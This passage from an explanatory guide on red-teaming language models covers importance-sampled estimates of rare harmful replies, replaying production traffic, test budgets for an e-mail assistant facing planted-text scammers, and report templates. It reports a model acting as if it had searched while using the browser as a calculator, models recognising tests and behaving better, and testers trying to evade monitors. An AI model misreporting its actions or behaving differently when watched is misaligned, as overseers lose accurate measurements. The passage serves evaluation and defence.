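The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, but if a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples, finding one by plain sampling takes about 10,000 replies, and measuring the rate takes many more. Angell and colleagues tested how much a small sample can miss by sending 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge's false alarms accumulate over many replies, but they probably don't explain most of the result for Llama, because the same judge flagged Olmo's replies to far fewer requests.

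To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make refusals less likely, sample k replies from this unsafe version, and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Here h is 1 if the judge counts reply x_i as harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of writing the reply, and Q is the unsafe version's probability of writing it. If 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.01%. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would include about 100 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would most likely include none.

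This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless but leading questions, so it can measure some failures that affect benign users. It requires the model's weights, which rules out most outside testers of commercial products. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries where those samples contained no harm, so it can't confirm the very small estimates, some below one in a billion. A finite sample can also give too low an estimate if the unsafe version seldom writes the kind of harmful replies that the original model gives.

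Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst-case risk on held-out queries, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some of its 25 wordings in the test set and others in the simulated deployment. Predicting risk for new wordings of a known request is easier than for a new request.

Other researchers are working on still rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how likely a random input is to make a small model produce a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if each of six stages has a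 10% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is one in a million, but estimating each stage takes only a modest sample.

Some older methods estimate exactly zero when their search finds no input that triggers the token. A tester should not report this as zero risk. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on which errors are worse. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but another method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were much worse. They tested only models with one, two and four layers, so whether their method works on a commercial model is still unknown.

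### Replaying production traffic

A developer with an earlier version in use can avoid much of the guesswork about what users will ask by testing the new model on real conversations. In what Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, a program randomly samples conversations with the old model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the team grades real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

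The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team improved its software after the release of GPT-5.4 but finalised its forecasts before looking at the results. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, across three releases and the nine categories for which both methods gave a forecast. In the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. A prompt set chosen for difficulty can show whether a model has improved on those prompts but still be a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary traffic.

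The simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no better on average. Of the 11 categories where the rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. The forecast is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a team can't know in advance.

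The largest miss was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If the test software had worked just like the product, the replayed rates would have been close to the real ones, but for the worst misses they were not. With test software that matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This check is worth running first when copying the method, because it needs no new model and shows how far the test set-up differs from the product.

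Replayed traffic also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluation runs as tests, but only about 5% of production conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. If it does, running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate of bad behaviour more precise without correcting it.

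Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live files and services could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls, and read-only connections to outside services. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the judging model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

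User conversations are private, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, so most outside testers can't replay a company's traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000. The forecasts are much less useful for choosing between two models. Using them to pick the better model worked only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

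The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so a company that builds on the model can't assume the same rates. The simulation also replaces only one reply. If a new model tends to reinforce a user's delusions over twenty turns, the test will show only how it responds to a conversation the old model had with the user. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns in early trials, but they were forecasting overall rates, not harm that builds up slowly.

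Sample size limits this method too. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The team proposes sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If risky conversations make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them should count one-fiftieth as much as it would in a plain random sample of the same size. This gives more precise estimates for the kinds of conversation the team already knows are risky, but it leaves fewer samples for finding unexpected failures.

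## Dividing the test budget and reporting the gaps

Test runs that a team uses to measure a known failure can't also be used to look for unknown ones. Tests covering scammers, hostile users, ordinary users and new model versions all need runs from the same budget and the same people to judge the results. How a team divides the runs and the judges' time depends partly on what it thinks red-teaming is for, and researchers disagree about that.

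### How widely a red team should look

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared 104 research papers and six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The exercises differed in purpose, threat model and outcome. Some developers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the exercises with experts ran for six or seven months before the model's release. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

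Some testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. This is a good reason to assign most runs to areas in advance instead of letting testers choose.

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI recommend that testers begin with the product's own safety specification, because a writing aid for novelists and a maths tutor for children may use the same model but need different rules. They also recommend simulating realistic attackers, who can send a hosted model only a limited number of queries but can fine-tune a model when they have its weights.

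They would then test the whole system, including the monitoring and staff around the product. Testers should try each safeguard separately as well as together, because a filter that catches only what the model already refuses adds no protection. Testers should also try to complete a harmful task without the monitor detecting it. Most of this advice concerns attackers, but for a workplace product Wang and colleagues recommend that some testers act as benign office users while others play an intruder who has logged in.

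Majumdar and colleagues ask what a team did or left undone that could make the system fail in real conditions, whether or not an attacker is involved. They ask this at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. Before anyone builds the system, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it should check whether staff get so many false alarms that they ignore real ones. After retirement, users may still expect the replacement to behave like the old system.

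Testing a scope this wide could use up any budget, and they accept that an organisation need not act on every risk its red team finds. Asking questions about the design early can save a lot of testing. For example, if the e-mail assistant's designers asked whether a summary needs clickable links, they might remove the links, which would take away most of what the scammer hopes to gain.

Sinha and colleagues propose merging AI red teams with computer-security ones, because attackers target the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe when combined, and good controls can secure a system even if its parts are insecure. Their opponents think AI differs so much from other software that it needs separate centres for reporting flaws and separate rewards for finding them. The argument for merging is convincing in the case of the scammer, whose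 message has to pass a spam filter before it reaches the model. The argument matters less for a user whose summary omits a date, though the paper also calls for randomised testing and better ways to find rare failures.

### When resisting attacks costs too much

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply the "real attackers" argument to spending. They ask whether most companies should pay for a model that resists attacks, given that such models usually make more errors on ordinary inputs.

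Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The two models then cost the same when

c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z

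If both kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The answer depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs and how common attacks are, the two numbers that companies are least likely to know. If a successful attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in this example could lose 32 points of accuracy and still break even. If only 10 inputs in a million are attacks, it could lose 0.05 points at the same cost ratio. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of live predictions, which limits how common attacks could be without anyone noticing.

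Training a robust model also costs more. If that adds D to the cost of each prediction, and both kinds of error cost c, the robust model pays for itself only when

c > D / (pA − z)

If 1% of inputs are attacks and accuracy falls by half a percentage point, paying an extra cent per prediction is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $2.22.

They reviewed eight published cases and concluded that measures outside machine learning would have dealt with most of them. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and took $77 million. Registering users in person and giving them a cryptographic key for later use would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other companies build on.

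This argument against buying robust models by default still leaves a reason to test for attacks, since a few hundred test runs may show that a cheap change, such as removing links, is enough. None of the paper's eight cases involves an agent built on a language model, and planting text in a web page takes much less skill than most of the attacks it discusses. The likelihood ratings for each type of attack also rest on the writers' own judgment. A team should use the formula with its own figures instead of adopting the paper's conclusion.

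### Do accidental failures belong to quality assurance?

If red-teaming means emulating adversaries, as Sinha and colleagues hold, a missing date in a summary is only a defect. Companies already have quality-assurance teams to find defects, and red-teamers are scarce. A buyer also learns very little from a term that covers every kind of testing. Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

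*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method that gives human testers structured instructions. It explicitly counts a search for harmful output from benign uses as red-teaming. The paper also distinguishes red-teaming from innocuous use of a system, which seems at first to support this objection, but the distinction depends on the tester's intention to make the system misbehave, not on the person the tester imitates.

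Their data also show how much a focus on attackers can miss. They sorted dialogues from three red-teaming datasets, and real conversations that users had flagged as bad, into 20 topics. The table gives each topic's share of the dialogues.

| Topic | Conversations flagged by users | Three red-teaming datasets combined |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.8% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.1% |
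| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 7.5% |

A flag doesn't prove harm, since a user may flag a recommendation just because it is useless. The red-teamers' instructions also led them to other topics, and all the dialogues date from early 2024 or before. Even so, a team that chose its topics from these datasets would hardly test advice, the subject users complained about most.

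Quality assurance doesn't automatically fill this gap, because its tests usually compare a product with a specification, which may not cover the behaviour that goes wrong. For example, no pre-release test measured the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The Copilot Chat error better supports the view that quality assurance can fill the gap, because a routine software test would have found it.

The objection is therefore reasonable as a proposal about staffing. Quality-assurance staff can draw random samples, compare paired inputs and check new releases, probably better than red-teamers can. Red-teamers are better suited to searching for harm that nobody thought to specify, including harm to benign users. But the threat model should list every row and name a person responsible for each, whichever team does the work. If each team assumes the other is testing for a failure, nobody will test for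 it.

### Hazard analysis and triggering conditions

Safety engineers have long studied failures that involve no attacker. In a hazard analysis, they start from a loss, such as an injury, and work back to the conditions that could cause it. One method, Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, examines each action a system can take and asks whether harm could follow if the system fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

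The e-mail assistant's only action is to show a summary, but the four questions still produce useful test cases.

| Problem | Possible harm | Condition to test |
|---|---|---|
| Needed content is missing | The user misses a deadline | The date appears only in a flattened table |
| The summary includes something it shouldn't | The user pays an old price | A colleague corrects the price four replies deep |
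| The summary comes at the wrong time | The user acts on outdated news | A reply arrives after the software has saved a summary |
| The summary stops too soon | The user never sees the final decision | The thread exceeds the model's input limit |

The third row could expose a fault in the surrounding software that no test of the model alone would find.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Separate standards cover faults (ISO 26262) and cyberattacks (ISO/SAE 21434). In ISO 21448, a "triggering condition" is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction, such as low sun that blinds a camera. The standard includes misuse that engineers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting the automation too much, but excludes deliberate abuse.

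The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. They try to reduce the known hazards through redesign and targeted tests, and the unknown ones by exposing the vehicle to varied real conditions. A team testing a language model likewise needs to run listed conditions repeatedly and to sample real use at random to find conditions missing from the list.

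Car makers have an advantage in listing triggering conditions because they can restrict a feature to motorways or daylight. People put almost anything in an e-mail, so the list for the assistant will be less complete. The team should add to the list whenever a random sample or a complaint reveals a new condition.

### What guidance and frameworks require

Official definitions differ on whether red-teaming needs an adversary. NIST's definition for computer security includes one. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a broader definition that covered unforeseen or undesirable behaviour as well as misuse, though it still described red teams as using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues criticise the order for not specifying who should take part, what resources they need and how they should report their findings.

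Majumdar and colleagues note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red-teaming as one part of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating a system. On this view, a team that has finished red-teaming still has other testing to do.

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for attacks and ordinary use. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to consider risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse once their duties apply. Their systems will also have to cope with errors, inconsistencies and attacks. The e-mail assistant probably falls into neither group, so meeting such a standard would be voluntary for its developers.

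Developers' frameworks give little help with everyday failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red-teaming as a structured process for finding harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, without specifying an attacker or an ordinary user. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concentrate on catastrophic risks, not everyday errors such as a wrong price in a summary. None of these documents covers how a team should divide its test runs. When NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even companies experienced in it asked for more concrete guidance.

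### Ten thousand runs for the e-mail assistant

Suppose the team testing the e-mail assistant has 10,000 runs to cover its release and the first two small changes afterwards. A run is one thread, one summary and one verdict. Users request 50,000 summaries a week. The team has decided in advance to release the assistant only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of summaries omit or misstate a date, sum or decision.

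| Part of the plan | Runs | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Scammer who can't rehearse | 800 | Puts each of 40 planted texts in 20 different threads |
| Scammer who rehearses | 1,000 | Runs 20 campaigns, each with 40 attempts and 10 final trials on new threads |
| Hostile user | 200 | Sends itself messages meant to misuse the summariser |
| Benign tasks, random sample | 3,000 | Draws real threads at random, with permission |
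| Benign tasks, hazard analysis | 600 | Runs 30 triggering conditions 20 times each |
| Ordinary variation | 1,600 | Summarises 400 threads and an altered copy of each, twice |
| Model changes | 1,600 | Summarises the same 400 threads twice after each of two changes |
| Reserve | 1,200 | Explores whatever the plan left out |

These shares reflect how many runs it takes to answer each question, not how much each kind of harm matters. One planted text that works proves a weakness, but measuring an error rate below 0.5% takes thousands of threads. The attackers' share is also fairly small because the assistant can't send, move or delete anything. If it could, an attacker could make it do those things, and the team should give the attacker rows several thousand more runs. A tool that reads only text written by its own user would need far fewer attacker runs.

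Even if none of the 20 campaigns succeeds, they support only a weak conclusion, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar campaigns is still 14%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 campaigns without a success, or nearly 3,000 runs. The final trials use new threads because a text the attacker refined on one thread may not work on another.

The random sample is the largest part of the test budget because the team uses it to judge whether the assistant meets the 0.5% limit. A larger sample mainly reduces the chance of rejecting a good assistant. With 3,000 threads, the team can release the assistant if it finds no more than eight errors, and an assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass about 85% of the time. With 1,500 threads, the team could allow no more than two errors, and the same assistant would pass only 42% of the time.

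Twenty runs of each triggering condition will usually reveal a failure that happens at least 14% of the time, but may easily miss a rarer one. When a condition causes failures, the team should count how often that condition occurs in real mail. If flattened tables appear in 1% of threads and spoil a fifth of the summaries of those threads, they cause about 100 bad summaries a week.

To test ordinary variation, the team could apply four kinds of change, such as typing errors and a different mail program's way of quoting replies, to English and German threads. That gives eight combinations with 50 threads each, or 400 in total. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the sample has to grow with the number of combinations if a team wants a reliable result for each one. Fifty threads are too few to show whether typing errors do slightly more damage in German than in English, but they are still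 useful for the overall comparison, which uses all 400.

The summaries of the unaltered threads also serve as the baseline for later changes, so a small change, such as a new line in the instruction to summarise, needs only 800 new runs. Larger changes need the full suite and a new budget.

Judging may take longer than the runs. In the STAR study, people spent 1,614 hours producing dialogues and 1,622 hours judging them. At five minutes per thread, a person would need 250 hours to check the random sample alone. The team can have a model judge all 3,000 summaries and ask people to check the ones it flags, but the team also has to know how many errors the model misses. To estimate this, the team could change a date or a sum in 100 correct summaries and count how many of these errors the model catches. If it catches 90, the team should lower the limit from eight errors to seven. Planted errors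 may be easier to spot than real ones, so this correction could still be too small.

### When to stop

The team should fix the size of the random sample in advance. If the team checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as they look good enough, it gives a bad assistant many chances to pass. It can safely stop early after a ninth error, because the assistant can no longer pass. The error rate measured at that point will slightly overstate the true rate.

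If an attack campaign succeeds, the team should instead pause, let the developers repair the weakness, and use the remaining campaigns on the repaired version. Campaigns that failed before the repair don't count towards the 14% bound, because they tested a different product. If the assistant fails the random sample, the repaired version likewise needs a new sample, since the developers may have fixed only the failures in the threads they saw. The reserve is too small for a new sample, so the team would need more runs or a later release date.

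The reserve should go to people with time to explore and permission to ignore the plan. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowdsourced team both open-ended instructions and ample resources, though they think that combination could produce more varied findings. Testers should use the reserve on areas that the other rows don't cover, and should not use it to extend a random sample that has just missed its limit.

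### A reporting template

Feffer and colleagues want every report to include the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system has had. Wang and colleagues add that testers should describe how the test differed from real use. The template below combines these items with the fields of a threat model. The last column is written for a hypothetical test in which the random sample produced five errors and no attack campaign succeeded.

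| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings, filters and tools | Release candidate with its normal spam filter |
| Actors tested | Who each tester imitated, and what that person wanted | Two kinds of scammer, a hostile user and an ordinary user |
| Variations sampled | Where the cases came from, and whether anyone selected them for causing failure | 3,000 random threads; 30 conditions from a hazard analysis; planted texts revised after each attempt |
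| Budgets | Runs, hours, money and expertise for each row | 1,000 runs for the scammer who rehearses; 250 hours of judging |
| Failure criteria | The result that counts as harm, the judge and its error rate | A wrong or missing date, sum or decision; the judge caught 90 of 100 planted errors |
| Follow-up | Repairs, the person responsible and the result of the retest | Longer input limit for threads over 50 messages; retested on new threads |
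| Untested conditions | Actors, languages, inputs and periods of use left out | Attachments; languages other than English and German; attackers with more than 40 attempts |
| Difference from real use | How the test set-up departed from the product | Users who gave permission may have less sensitive mail than others |
| Claim | The strongest statement the results support | Fewer than about 0.4% of summaries have such errors, at 95% confidence, if future threads resemble the sample |

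The failure criteria should include who judged the replies, because the choice of judges can change the result. In the STAR study, annotators from the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 41% for other annotators.

The claim should be narrow enough that a reader could prove it wrong. At 50,000 summaries a week, the example allows for nearly 200 bad ones, and reporting only that the assistant "passed red-teaming" leaves that number out. The claim about attacks needs a separate sentence, such as "In 20 campaigns of 40 attempts each, we found no planted text that worked on new threads."

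### Signs of a poor report

- **A success rate appears without the number of attempts.** Wang and colleagues point out that a team with one successful jailbreak can report a 100% failure rate, or 1% if it also tries 99 that don't work. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases.
- **The report uses failures found by search as an estimate of everyday risk.**
- **The report gives zero failures but no sample size or judge error rate.**
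- **Nearly all the findings concern one kind of harm.** The testers may have run short of time and stayed with what was easy.
- **The testers used the bare model, but the claim covers the product.** Filters, stored summaries and account limits can all change the result, for better or worse.
- **The team set the failure criterion after seeing the results.** It could then have chosen a criterion that the system happened to meet.
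- **The report lists no untested conditions.** Every test leaves some out, so an empty field means that nobody looked for them or that somebody removed them.
- **No result would have delayed the release.** If the team can't say what finding would have changed its decision, the test had little chance of protecting anyone.
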